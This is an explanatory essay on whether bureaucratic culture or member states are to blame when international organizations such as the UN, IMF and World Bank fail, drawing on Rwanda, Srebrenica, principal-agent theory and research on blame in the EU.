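# Who is to blame when international organizations fail: their bureaucratic culture or their member states?

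## What counts as a failure, and what it means to blame someone for it

An international organization is a standing body that governments create by agreement, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It has member states, a governing body where those states make decisions, and a permanent staff called the secretariat. Governments set up these organizations to do what no single state can easily do alone, such as policing a ceasefire or lending to countries in a financial crisis, and some have failed badly at those tasks.

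Two UN failures dominate the scholarly argument about why international organizations fail. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered about 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, while UN peacekeepers were in the country. Two weeks into the killing, the Security Council, the UN organ responsible for peace and security, voted to withdraw most of those peacekeepers. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the Council had declared a "safe area" and that a Dutch UN battalion was guarding. Over the following days, the Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys.

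The killers bear the guilt for the killing, and the dispute is about the people who might have stopped them. Some scholars blame the habits and beliefs of the UN's staff, others blame the governments that direct and fund it, and others blame the terms on which those governments delegated the task. The answer matters to anyone designing a new organization, including an international body for AI, because fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place.

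### Who can stop what

"The UN failed" could mean that its member states failed, that its staff failed, or both. *The politics of IO performance* (Gutner and Thompson, 2010) treats an organization's performance as the work of both groups. Under the UN's rules, each group can block different things.

Under the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, fifteen states sit on the Security Council. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Except on procedure, a Council decision needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, so any of them can veto it. In practice, the Council does not treat an abstention as a veto. All UN member states have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

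The Council's mandate for a peacekeeping mission sets out the peacekeepers' task and the means they may use, but it does not provide the soldiers. The drafters of the Charter expected states to promise troops in advance through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. UN officials therefore have to ask governments for troops for each mission, and any government can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw its troops later.

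The UN's funding works in a similar way. The General Assembly approves the budget by a two-thirds majority and divides the bill among the members. Jose Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) puts the regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion and the latest annual peacekeeping budget at $5.1 billion. But members can approve a budget and then not pay their share. In July 2026 the UN's controller warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless more came in. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that he also expected the United States, the largest contributor, to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more. The United States has since planned to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. A state can lose its vote in the Assembly only once its arrears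 reach two full years of dues.

Governments also choose the head of the staff. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. In the current contest, the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had eleven of the fifteen votes in the Council's tenth straw poll on November 30, 2026, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). On December 4, the Council still had not agreed on a successor to António Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the month, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

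The secretariat's formal powers look slight by comparison. Under the United Nations' *Chapter XV*, the part of the Charter on staff, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter he thinks may threaten peace, and neither he nor his staff may take instructions from a government. But the staff also run the missions day to day, read the cables from the field and write many of the reports on which the Council relies. Although they cannot make states act, they have considerable influence over what information and options states see.

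Political scientists describe this arrangement as one between principals, who hand over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, a study of the European Union, lists several ways principals can discipline an agent: they can control budgets and appointments, pass new legislation that overrides the agent, or revise its mandate. But states must agree among themselves before they can use most of these tools, and where they disagree, the staff gain some freedom to act on their own.

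### Failure by whose standard?

In their 1999 paper *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore defined dysfunction as behaviour that undermines an organization's stated goals, whatever its cause. They kept the word "pathology" for dysfunction that an observer can trace to bureaucratic culture, meaning the rules, routines and shared beliefs through which staff understand their work. A writer who calls every UN disaster a pathology therefore assumes, without argument, that bureaucratic culture caused them all.

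An organization can have a bad outcome without being dysfunctional, because some problems are too hard for it or lie mostly outside its control. Gutner and Thompson, for example, would not blame the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization for the depletion of fish stocks, but they would still ask whether it collects catch data efficiently and monitors the fishing in its waters. By the same reasoning, a massacre does not by itself show that the peacekeepers nearby performed badly. That depends on what they could have done with the troops and permissions they had, and on what would have happened without them.

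An organization's stated goals are also a debatable standard for judging failure. Members of the International Whaling Commission hold opposite views of its performance, depending on whether they hunt whales. Gutner and Thompson distinguish an organization's official goals from its operative ones (what it is really trying to do), and note that a government may not mind failure on one kind if it gets what it wants on the other. A state that doesn't want to fight in someone else's civil war may be content with a small UN force that is visibly present and does little. Barnett and Finnemore concede that dysfunction can suit some members, but they still measure organizations against their public mission, because the organizations draw their authority from the claim that they accomplish it. That seems the right standard for Rwanda and Srebrenica, though some states on the Security Council may never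 have shared the goal in practice.

### Four places to look for a cause

Barnett and Finnemore sort explanations of dysfunction into four types, according to whether the cause lies inside or outside the organization and whether it is material (money, posts, power) or cultural (beliefs, norms, habits).

| | Inside the organization | Outside the organization |
|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Departments compete for budgets, staff and turf | States pursue their own interests and deny the organization better options |
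| **Cultural** | Staff follow rules and beliefs that have drifted away from the mission | The organization copies what the wider world regards as legitimate, whether or not it works |

Competition between departments is a familiar kind of office politics. For example, two UN departments that both want to run a new mission might settle the dispute by splitting the command. Each would protect its budget, but the mission would have two bosses.

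The IMF offers a real example of states' influence. It normally lends on condition that the borrower changes its economic policies. Gutner and Thompson cite research by James Vreeland that attributes some of the Fund's weak results to powerful member states, which pressed it to lend without strictly enforcing those conditions. An observer who saw only the loans might blame a lax staff. The political scientist Robert Keohane made the general point to Barnett and Finnemore that international organizations often adopt policies because they are weak and lack autonomy.

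Barnett and Finnemore illustrate the influence of outside culture with arms-export control, where many of the arrangements involve numerous states. They argue that this is because cooperation among many states has come to look legitimate, and that no evidence shows it is the most efficient way to stop the exports.

Barnett and Finnemore use elections to illustrate the effect of culture inside the organization. The UN has run elections in many countries after civil wars, and its officials came to treat a completed vote as the sign of a successful mission, so they held votes even where the evidence suggested it was too early. On this account, the voting in Bosnia ratified the ethnic separation that outsiders had intervened to prevent. Barnett and Finnemore describe five such mechanisms, which they present as tendencies that depend on circumstances. They also insist that the same sort of culture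 can produce good work.

The cells overlap. A weak leader is an internal problem, but member states picked the leader. An incoherent mandate and a refusal to send help when it is needed both come from outside, and Gutner and Thompson's version of the table puts them in the same cell. But the states may have written the mandate years earlier without foreseeing the result, which is one reason to treat the terms of delegation as a separate possible cause.

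### Cause, responsibility and remedy

"Who is to blame?" combines three questions: what caused the failure, who is morally or legally responsible for it, and what change would prevent it from happening again. Each question can lead to different people.

Causal responsibility depends on whether the outcome would have been different had someone acted differently. Moral responsibility depends more on what people knew, what they could do and what they owed to the victims. An official who withholds a warning does wrong even if every government would have ignored it and the outcome would have been the same. Legal responsibility depends partly on who can be sued. Dutch courts ruled that the UN was immune from suit over Srebrenica and that the Dutch state was liable for a small part of the loss, but neither ruling measures how much either contributed to the massacre.

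People looking for a remedy start with what they can change. Any amendment to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so nobody can abolish the veto unless every country that holds it agrees. Reorganizing a department of the secretariat is much easier. Reformers will therefore tend to work on the secretariat whatever caused the failure, so a long list of staff reforms is poor evidence that the staff were at fault.

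Even the question of what caused a failure is easy to get wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that action in a crisis requires the staff to ask for it and the states to agree. Staff ask with probability 0.2, and states agree to a request with probability 0.1, so action follows in 2% of cases (0.2 × 0.1). A reform could raise the probability that staff ask to 0.9, the probability that states agree to 0.8, or both.

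| | States agree, if asked: 0.1 | States agree, if asked: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff ask: 0.2** | 2% | 16% |
| **Staff ask: 0.9** | 9% | 72% |

Changing the staff alone adds 7 percentage points, and changing the states alone adds 14. Changing both adds 70, which is 49 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 49 points (0.7 × 0.7) appear only when both change, so they can't be credited to either one alone. If the staff reform comes first, it seems to add 7 points and the states' change 63. In the opposite order, the states' change seems to add 14 and the staff reform 56. One could average the two orders, as game theorists do when they divide a joint gain, and credit the staff with 31.5 points and the states with 38.5. This average is a convention for sharing credit and adds no information about what happened.

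Counting the visible lapses also misleads. At the starting values, 98 crises in 100 go without action. In 80 of them the staff never asked, and in 18 they asked and the states refused. Changing the states alone would do twice as much good as changing the staff alone. But an investigator with access to every file might well conclude that the secretariat was the main problem, because the staff failed to ask more than four times as often as the states refused.

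This assumes that staff make requests without considering the likely answer, but experienced officials seldom do. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) discusses the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". Its example is a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will probably accept. Congress passes them all, and the president looks powerful, though he has only limited his requests to what Congress would accept. A secretariat that sends the Security Council only welcome proposals would have a similar record of acceptance.

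Suppose the staff ask only when they expect the states to agree, and their forecasts are always right. The states are willing to act in 10 crises out of 100. The staff ask in those 10, the states agree each time, and the staff keep quiet in the other 90. The record shows no refusals by the states, so assigning blame by subtraction attributes the whole shortfall to the staff. But requiring the staff to ask every time would produce 90 refusals and no additional action. If the states instead became willing to act in 80 crises, the staff would ask in those 80, and action would rise from 10% to 80% without any reform of the secretariat.

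Now suppose that the states were willing to act in 80 crises, but that the staff, remembering past refusals, wrongly expected agreement in only ten and asked only in those. The written record would still show ten requests, ten agreements and 90 crises with no request, but the order to ask would now raise action from 10% to 80% of crises. Bachrach and Baratz suggest calling such errors the "rule of misanticipated reactions". We cannot tell the two cases apart by subtraction, because subtraction requires one factor to stay fixed while the other changes, and here whether staff ask depends on the answer they expect.

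What governments do can also depend on whether officials ask, because governments find it harder to do nothing after a public request than when nobody has made one. To separate the causes, a historian needs evidence of whether governments would have refused requests that nobody made: what diplomats told officials in private, what governments were saying in their own capitals, and what happened when somebody asked anyway.

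Even that evidence may not settle which of the four cells a silence belongs in. Officials who are refused often enough stop asking, and their successors may learn not to ask without learning why. The silence is then truly part of the bureaucratic culture, even though governments caused it. Barnett and Finnemore allow for something close to this when they write that conflicting demands from states can leave an organization with structures or missions that are prone to pathology.

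## The case that bureaucratic culture is to blame

Governments create international organizations, pay for them and can overrule them, so anyone who blames the staff for a failure has to explain how the staff had enough power to cause it. Barnett and Finnemore found an explanation in the work of Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied the rise of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. In their 1999 article, and at greater length in their 2004 book *Rules for the World*, they argue that a secretariat is a bureaucracy like any other, and that the features that make bureaucracies powerful can also lead them to defeat their own purposes.

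### Where a secretariat gets its authority

Weber contrasted modern officials with older kinds of ruler, such as charismatic leaders, whom people follow for their gifts, and lords, whom people obey out of tradition. Officials have what is usually called rational-legal authority, which means that people obey them because of the office they hold. A clerk who turns down an application can say that those are the rules, and most people accept the decision because they regard impersonal rules as a rational way to decide things.

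Officials also have power because their training, files and long experience give them information that politicians lack. Politicians therefore come to rely on them to shape policy as well as carry it out. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, has had influence over development policy well out of proportion to its share of aid money. Barnett and Finnemore attribute this to its experts, who for decades were among the most respected in the field.

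Both kinds of authority depend on officials appearing to have no politics. UN officials describe peacekeepers as neutral servants of the Security Council's resolutions, and they work hard to avoid looking like the instrument of any great power. Weber thought this neutrality could be a myth, because officials always serve some set of values, whether or not they admit it.

Staff can use this authority to decide how governments see a problem. Dirk Salomons, who joined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1970, recalls in *On the Agency and Pathology of International Organizations* (2022) that it was then pushing its member states to treat world hunger as a matter of poverty. Staff also decide which category a person belongs to. At the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, the working definition of "refugee" affects the lives of thousands of people. According to Barnett and Finnemore, UNHCR officials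 came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, and so saw no need to consult them about asylum or going home.

The work also tends to grow. UN officials who train a country's police soon find that the police need courts, the courts need lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law. Powerful governments often support such programmes, but the officials running them may believe they are acting on the organization's values rather than any government's orders.

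### Why state-centred theories can't test for this

When the 1999 article appeared, the two leading schools of international relations theory both treated international organizations as tools of states. Realists stressed competition between states, while neoliberals stressed their efforts to cooperate, but both had borrowed from economics the idea that an organization exists because it solves problems for its members. This seems to imply that states would abandon an organization that performed badly, and that any surviving organization must be useful. Barnett and Finnemore reply that organizations often fail repeatedly in the same way, and that their members neither punish nor close them.

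Barnett and Finnemore also criticize the method of scholars who model international organizations as tools of states. Such a model excludes the possibility that an organization has aims of its own. If the staff and the great powers favour the same policy, these scholars will credit the great powers, and they will have no reason to look for cases in which the staff acted independently. Barnett and Finnemore accept that the great powers may really be behind a given policy, but object that these scholars have assumed this without testing it. Testing it, they say, would require researchers to follow policies from their origins through to the field and look for places where practice departed from what had been agreed.

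This criticism has less force against principal-agent theory, which assumes that agents have their own goals. But it is hard to say what a secretariat wants. A lawyer has a practice and an income that don't depend on any one client, while a secretariat owes its existence and its mission statement to the states it serves. Some scholars of American government, starting with the economist William Niskanen, assumed that bureaucrats want larger budgets and wider jurisdiction. Yet many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations in the 1990s. Barnett and Finnemore conclude that researchers should study what officials value, and that much of this comes from their professions. That is good advice, but a principal-agent theorist could follow it too, by using fieldwork to learn what the staff want and then asking how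 well governments control them.

### Five ways to defeat a mission

Principal-agent theorists usually worry about agents who shirk or pursue private ends. But the officials in Barnett and Finnemore's examples mostly follow the rules and apply their training, and the organization can still fail. If this is right, dismissing those officials would achieve little, because their successors would learn the same habits.

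Two ordinary features of bureaucracy make this possible. Rules and routines allow a large staff to respond predictably to complicated problems, but people who follow a routine for long enough can lose sight of its purpose. Dividing the work among specialists brings more knowledge to each part of it, but each specialist then sees less of the whole. Barnett and Finnemore derive five mechanisms from these features.

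They call the first "the irrationality of rationalization". Staff write procedures to reach a goal, become good at them, and then begin to choose goals that suit the procedures. The UN, for example, tends to treat a completed election as a successful mission. At the World Bank, one observer found that staff kept collecting the data they had always collected and based their development goals on it, instead of setting the goals first and then collecting the data they needed.

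Another of their examples is weaker. When the UN took on civil conflicts after the Cold War, it sent peacekeepers trained to stand between two national armies that had agreed to a ceasefire. Some observers thought the soldiers brought the wrong equipment and attitudes, and so undermined their own mandates. But peacekeeping units were the only instrument available in sufficient numbers, so the UN may have chosen them as much because it lacked alternatives as because they were familiar.

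"Bureaucratic universalism" is the habit of applying one formula everywhere. Officials who deal with many countries need general categories, which leave out local detail. In the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF told governments to cut their budgets and raise interest rates, roughly the same advice it had given in Latin America. Critics pointed out that the Asian governments had not been spending recklessly, and that austerity did little to reassure investors. The IMF later admitted that its advice had made matters worse. The UN similarly moved staff from Cambodia to Bosnia and Somalia, assuming that what they had learned in one war would apply in the next.

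The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Officials make a small exception to a safety rule after weighing the risk. Nothing goes wrong, so they make it again with less debate. Eventually the people who remember the debate leave, and their successors assume the exception is normal procedure.

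Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of this process in an international organization, but they suggest that it happened at UNHCR. International law forbids forced repatriation, and before 1980 the agency insisted that refugees return home only safely and by choice. Over the following years it began to weigh those conditions against other goals, such as building peace, and more refugees went back involuntarily. The evidence includes UNHCR's protection manuals, which are a good guide to how staff thought, and the resolutions of its Executive Committee. The resolutions are more ambiguous because governments sit on the committee, and those that host many refugees have their own reasons for wanting them to leave.

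Insulation, the fourth mechanism, occurs when staff stop taking in information that would show them they were wrong. It is more likely where most staff share a profession and where success is hard to measure. Economists dominated the World Bank for much of its history. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared the Bank's description of Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, with what historians, geographers and demographers knew about it. The Bank's description bore little resemblance to theirs, but it presented a country with exactly the problems the Bank knew how to solve. Ferguson connects this description to a long series of failed projects. The researcher Jarat Chopra observed that UN officials had arranged the "lessons-learned" conferences on Somalia so that nothing embarrassing could come out of them.

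The last mechanism, "cultural contestation", is a conflict between beliefs inside one organization, rather than the usual bureaucratic competition for budgets and posts. UNHCR's Protection Division has tended to see itself as the refugees' lawyer and to insist on their rights. The regional bureaus, which deal with governments and peace negotiations, have been more willing to risk returning refugees early if that might help settle a conflict or satisfy member states. Senior managers can end such an argument by overruling one side, but then they lose the benefit of having specialists. Often they leave it unresolved, and the organization pursues both policies at once. Barnett and Finnemore attribute the UN's contradictory policies in Bosnia to a conflict of this kind, between neutrality and the protection of civilians.

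The theory identifies a risk of failure both when staff think too much alike (insulation) and when they think too differently (contestation). This makes it hard to test, because one explanation or the other could fit almost any secretariat that has already failed.

### When it happens, and what the theory leaves open

Barnett and Finnemore expect to find the first three mechanisms to a limited degree in every bureaucracy. A vague mission, weak feedback from outside, and strong professional identities among the staff make these mechanisms worse and can also produce insulation and contestation. Officials trying to eradicate a disease can count the remaining cases and will notice if their procedures aren't working, but officials trying to promote peace have no such number to check. The article compares organizations with such vague missions to political science departments, which also have few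 clear tests of success and no serious fear of closure.

Member states control some of the conditions in which a bureaucratic culture develops. They write the organization's mandate, and they often leave it vague because they couldn't agree on anything more precise. They also decide whether poor performance has consequences. A culture that developed under a vague mandate and lax supervision would still be a cause of failure, but governments would have helped to create it.

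The theory does not predict that a given secretariat will fail. Barnett and Finnemore describe the link between their mechanisms and mission-defeating behaviour as "probabilistic, not deterministic". They compare their approach to the discovery of the structure of DNA, because knowing what a thing is made of helps to explain what it can do, even without a law that one event must follow another. However, they do not estimate the probabilities, and the article's examples are brief illustrations, several of which they introduce with "might" or "possible".

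They allow that culture can do good as well as harm, and they concede that the demands of states may override it altogether. So a reader can accept the whole theory and still hold that member states caused a particular disaster.

*Rules for the World* supplied the detail that the article lacked, with long case histories of the IMF, UNHCR and the UN Secretariat's response to the genocide in Rwanda. In the UNHCR chapter, a "repatriation culture" leads officials to return refugees to homes that are not yet safe. In the Rwanda chapter, officials committed to impartiality mistake a genocide for a civil war with two guilty sides. The histories show how each culture developed and affected the way staff understood events, but Barnett and Finnemore did not design them to test the theory against rival theories.

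### What later research has added

The phrase "the culture of the UN" now seems too general. *Theorizing Decision-Making in International Bureaucracies* (Oksamytna, Tansey and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 200 interviews with UN peacekeeping officials to examine how they respond when a host government violates the norms their mission is meant to promote. Some condemn the government publicly, some keep quiet, and some downplay or conceal the violation.

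Where an official falls on this range depends partly on how political the department's work is, which professions it employs and whom it deals with. These departmental influences support the idea of separate cultures within one organization. But the official's earlier experience, job security and time in the country also matter, as do the post's rank and distance from the field. Job security is a material interest. If an official keeps quiet for fear of losing his post, a better contract may do more good than changing the organization's beliefs. Oksamytna and colleagues stress that all these factors only predispose officials to respond in a certain way.

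Comparing teams within one agency could provide good evidence about culture, because they all answer to the same governing body. *Beyond the Mandate*, a Columbia SIPA commentary on UNHCR, reports that some of the agency's teams have developed more adaptive habits, centred on protecting refugees, and often perform better under pressure. This fits the culture explanation, but a proper comparison would also have to account for the different crises and host governments that the teams face.

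Other research helps to explain why bad habits last. In his farewell speech as Secretary-General in 2016, Ban Ki-moon praised UN staff for their courage and the organization for embodying a "common humanity". In *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall*, von Billerbeck points out that his audience was the staff, who presumably needed less convincing than the UN's critics. She calls this practice of praising an organization to its own staff self-legitimation, and argues that organizations with contradictory identities do more of it. Staff who need to believe in their organization may find it harder to accept evidence of its failures.

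*Working for World Peace* (Christian 2023) draws on more than 50 interviews to study cynicism among the staff of international organizations, whose ideals often conflict with conditions on the ground. Cynical officials don't fit easily into Barnett and Finnemore's account, in which culture shapes what people want and how they see the world. An official may see that a policy isn't working but carry it out anyway, because he has decided that nothing he says will change it or that open criticism would only help the organization's enemies.

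Cultures can also change from within. *Internal Dynamics as Drivers of Change in International Organizations* (2023) follows the rebuilding of the World Bank's Economics Department and finds that individual advocates, professional groups and administrative units can all start change. So the professional solidarity that insulated the Bank's economists in Lesotho can also help staff reform an organization. This supports the claim that staff matter independently of states, and it makes them more responsible for the habits they leave in place.

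In the most important revision to this case, many later writers treat culture and outside pressure as parts of one process. In *Hypocrisy Trap*, Weaver argues that the World Bank so often says one thing and does another because outsiders' demands conflict with its bureaucracy's own goals. She thinks some hypocrisy is almost inevitable under those conditions. *Claiming impartiality. Peacebuilding Agencies as Actors in Multiple Fields of Global Governance*, a conference paper from June 2026, finds a similar conflict in peacebuilding. Most peacebuilding agencies have committed to impartiality or neutrality, but rebuilding a state after a war is political work. The paper argues that this is why they keep presenting political choices as technical ones.

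*The Future of United Nations Peacekeeping in a Fragmenting World* (Reeder 2025) is the fullest recent restatement of this case. Reeder uses Barnett and Finnemore's idea that staff reinterpret norms to explain why UN missions have retreated from promoting democracy and human rights while their mandates still mention both. He begins with outside pressures. The United States has reduced its support, China and Russia have gained influence, and host governments have learned how much they can obstruct a mission that needs their consent. South Sudan's government imposed more than 700 restrictions on the UN mission there between 2017 and 2021. In 2023, Mali's military government, angered by the UN mission's reporting on human rights, demanded that the mission leave, and the Security Council ended it.

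Mission leaders have adapted by softening critical reports, lowering their targets and offering technical help in place of political pressure. Each concession keeps the mission in the country a little longer, and over time concessions become routine. This closely resembles the normalization of deviance, except that it begins with a threat from a government. The officials may also be right that a timid mission protects more people than an expelled one. Their caution would be a pathology in Barnett and Finnemore's sense if they kept softening reports where no government was likely to retaliate, because they had come to see this as good practice.

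Some critical scholars go further and suspect that powerful states get their way partly through bureaucratic culture. *Critical Theory and International Organizations* (2025) calls for research into how recruitment, the production of knowledge and organizational culture serve those states' interests. One of its examples is the IMF's policy on capital controls, the limits that governments place on money crossing their borders. The IMF's founding agreement gave it little authority over these controls, but the Fund adopted an "institutional view" on them in 2012 and revised it in 2022. Barnett and Finnemore might see this as a secretariat using its expertise to enlarge its own mandate. The chapter argues instead that the lack of a mandate was no obstacle because the policy suited the advanced capitalist states.

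## The case that member states are to blame

Keohane remarked to Barnett and Finnemore that international organizations often adopt policies out of weakness. On this view, officials choose a bad policy because governments have ruled out everything better, not because of their own bureaucratic habits. They have to choose "between the bad and the awful", as Barnett and Finnemore put it. An outsider who sees the chosen policy, but not the alternatives that governments refused, may well mistake the organization's weakness for incompetence.

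Governments can restrict the staff's choices without meaning any harm. If they disagree about a war, they may give peacekeepers a vague mandate and leave them to interpret it under fire. They may agree on a task but withhold the resources for it, as when they sent far fewer troops to Bosnia's safe areas than UN commanders had asked for. Or they may support an organization's mission in general but oppose carrying it out in a particular case, as when the United States resisted a stronger UN force for Rwanda. Better officials could not have supplied the agreement or the troops, though they might have said more plainly in public what was lacking.

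Blaming member states can be too easy, because in a loose sense governments could have prevented any failure. To blame them for a particular disaster, a historian has to identify a decision that particular governments made or avoided, and show that a different one would have changed the outcome. Barnett and Finnemore also cite research showing that international and nongovernmental organizations successfully promoted human rights, weapons and environmental policies that strong states did not at first support. The more persuasive state-centred theories therefore accept that secretariats have some influence, and try to explain when governments override it.

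### How powerful states get around the rules

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone explains how the United States could control the IMF with about 17% of the votes. He argues that every international organization departs to some degree from its written rules, mainly to protect the interests of powerful states. He also summarizes this argument in *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013).

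The written rules cover matters such as voting and committee seats, and they settle most decisions in ordinary times. Informal power is the ability to get a result outside these rules, for example by lobbying the head of the organization or shaping the agenda before a meeting. Powerful states have better information and easier access to senior staff. Other states also tend to defer to them on matters they don't much care about themselves.

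A state's influence also depends on how well it could do without the organization and how much its departure would hurt everyone else. Stone calls this structural power. The United States can often get more from a trading partner by bargaining with it one-on-one than by going through the World Trade Organization (WTO), and most countries lack that option. A state with good alternatives can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests, while weaker states can, because breaking the promise would leave them worse off.

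Under an unwritten bargain, weaker states get a larger share of the formal votes and seats than their strength would justify, and in return they let powerful states take temporary control when the stakes are high. If a leading state interferes constantly, membership stops being worthwhile for the others, but if it can never interfere, it may disengage. The organization's design affects how easily a powerful state can interfere. Stone argues that a weak Executive Board and opaque decision-making make interference easier in the IMF. In WTO disputes, where judgments need legal reasons, a government that tries to manipulate the outcome risks looking illegitimate.

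Stone worked in the IMF's archives, interviewed its staff and directors, and analysed its records of loan conditions. He expected American influence to appear in exceptions to the rules, which the Fund would make for countries important to the United States when those countries urgently needed money. He illustrated this with five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001. He concluded that the Fund had tilted so far towards American preferences that it had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. But an organization that resists American pressure can suffer too. When the Security Council would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States marginalized it.

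If this is correct, routine decisions are poor evidence of who is in control. A researcher who studied a hundred routine loans might find that the staff had decided nearly all of them and conclude that the staff run the Fund, even though the few loans that mattered to the US government had gone through another channel.

Other researchers agree that unwritten rules matter but disagree about whose interests they serve. In one of the articles that Stone introduced in 2013, Jeffrey Chwieroth argues that informal governance at the IMF takes place among the staff as well as among the member states. In another, Mareike Kleine plays down state power in the EU and argues that governments bend the voting rules to help colleagues in real political difficulty at home. In a third, Kevin Morrison finds that the World Bank used to favour developing countries with seats on its Executive Board, but did so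 less after reforms. In his account, the United States and other donors used informal influence to bring about those reforms, so interference by powerful states can also improve an organization. *Formal governance matters* (2025) argues that scholars have neglected what states do in the IMF's official structures, where votes are rare.

Stone's theory fits financial crises better than neglected wars. It explains how a government takes over when it cares intensely about the outcome, but a peacekeeping mission may fail because no powerful government cared enough to help it. The permanent members of the Security Council also need informal channels less because they have the veto.

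### Why governments undermine what they founded

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) argues that member states in general, not only the strongest, have reasons to interfere once an organization exists, and that this interference hinders good performance more than anything the staff do.

Principal-agent theorists usually associate "moral hazard", the temptation to pursue one's own ends at the expense of agreed goals, with the agent. Lall thinks that in international organizations the principals, the member states, misbehave. Officials may want bigger budgets and more influence, but they are more likely to get them if governments and other donors believe that the organization works. Officials can rarely force a state to comply, so they rely on persuasion, and a good record makes them more persuasive. Many also believe in the organization's aims, either because the job attracts such people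 or because they come to share those aims at work.

Governments' incentives change after they create an organization. Beforehand, each government expects to gain from a common programme and has reason to design it well. Later, circumstances change unexpectedly, and a government finds it can use the organization for something it now wants more. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, in which the policy people sincerely prefer in advance is not the one they prefer when the time comes to act.

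An invented example shows how this could strip an organization of most of its value without driving its members out. Suppose that ten states found an agency whose common programme is worth a net 6 units a year to each of them. Any member can press the staff to divert money to a pet project, which brings that member 4 units and takes 1 unit from each of the other nine. Whatever the others do, a state is 4 units better off if it presses. But when all ten press, each gains 4 units and loses 9, so the agency's value to each member falls from 6 units to 1. Each state stays because 1 unit is better than nothing, and keeps pressing because it would lose 4 units if it stopped alone. This would help explain why governments keep organizations that fail repeatedly, which Barnett and Finnemore saw as a problem for theories that treat organizations as useful tools of states.

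Governments face a similar temptation at home. They promise low inflation and then want low interest rates before an election, so many have handed control of rates to an independent central bank. States could try the same by writing wide autonomy into an international organization's rules, but Lall argues that no central authority exists to enforce those rules against the states.

States also can't predict which issues will later threaten their interests, so they often misjudge how much control to keep. Changing the rules usually takes a large majority, and a government that wants its way sooner will break or bypass them. Doing so does some harm to its reputation, so the written rules still have some effect. But Lall expects only a weak link between an organization's formal autonomy and its autonomy in practice.

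He defines policy autonomy as the ability to choose which problems within the mandate to work on, and how to address them, without interference from states. It is greater when the staff propose programmes and draft the budget, when no single state can block a decision, and when some of the money comes from sources other than governments. UN peacekeeping does poorly on at least the last two counts, because a permanent member can veto a mission and governments supply nearly all the money and troops.

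Lall argues that allies such as charities, companies and other international organizations can help protect a secretariat's autonomy if the rules can't guarantee it. They can lobby governments on the secretariat's behalf, publicize interference or provide money. But many partnerships are only for show, and he expects allies to help only if they work closely with the organization, share its aims and have substantial resources compared with its own. He also expects technical work to discourage interference, because a government that can't follow a proposal will struggle to write a rival one, or even to work out whether it stands to lose.

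Here the two explanations nearly contradict each other. Lall values expertise because it keeps governments out, while Barnett and Finnemore fear that it can also keep out evidence that the experts are wrong. Lall reads their theory as implying that organizations with more autonomy perform worse, and he uses ratings of 53 organizations to test the opposite prediction. That reading overstates their claim, since they think a bureaucratic culture can also produce good work.

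Lall's reasons for trusting officials are stronger against the claim that they are selfish than against the claim that they make mistakes. The World Bank economists who misdescribed Lesotho may have believed entirely in development. Officials can be committed to a goal without knowing what it requires, and their commitment can make bad news harder to accept. Lall's point about budgets also assumes that donors can recognize good performance. Where success is hard to measure, as in peacebuilding, officials may get just as much funding by appearing to succeed.

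### Do governments use organizations as scapegoats?

If governments cause many of these failures, they have a motive to blame someone else. Some scholars have suggested that governments join international organizations partly to have a scapegoat. So many people are involved in decisions that the public can't tell who made them, and officials who depend on governments will hesitate to contradict them. If governments routinely succeed in shifting blame, the public record will exaggerate the organization's share of the fault.

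Political scientists tested this reasoning on newspaper coverage of four failures of the European Union (EU) and found that the kind of failure makes a large difference. They distinguished failures to act, in which members can't agree on any serious policy, failures to perform, in which the organization adopts a policy that doesn't work, and failures to comply, in which members ignore a policy that looks adequate.

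They expected individual governments to take most of the blame for failures to act or comply, because the governments that wanted action would name those that had blocked it or broken the rules. When a joint policy performs badly, no single culprit stands out, and every government can say it had to compromise.

The researchers chose the EU because its procedures are so complicated that governments should find it easy to avoid blame. They compared two failures in foreign policy and two in climate policy. They collected 574 statements from eight newspapers in Germany, France, Britain and Austria. In each statement, an identifiable speaker blamed an identifiable target.

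| EU failure | Type of failure | Share of statements blaming individual states |
|---|---|---|
| No joint response to the Libyan crisis of 2011 | To act | 57% |
| Sanctions on Russia over Ukraine from 2014 | To perform | 31% |
| National plans under the Paris climate agreement | To comply | 53% |
| The emissions trading scheme | To perform | 14% |

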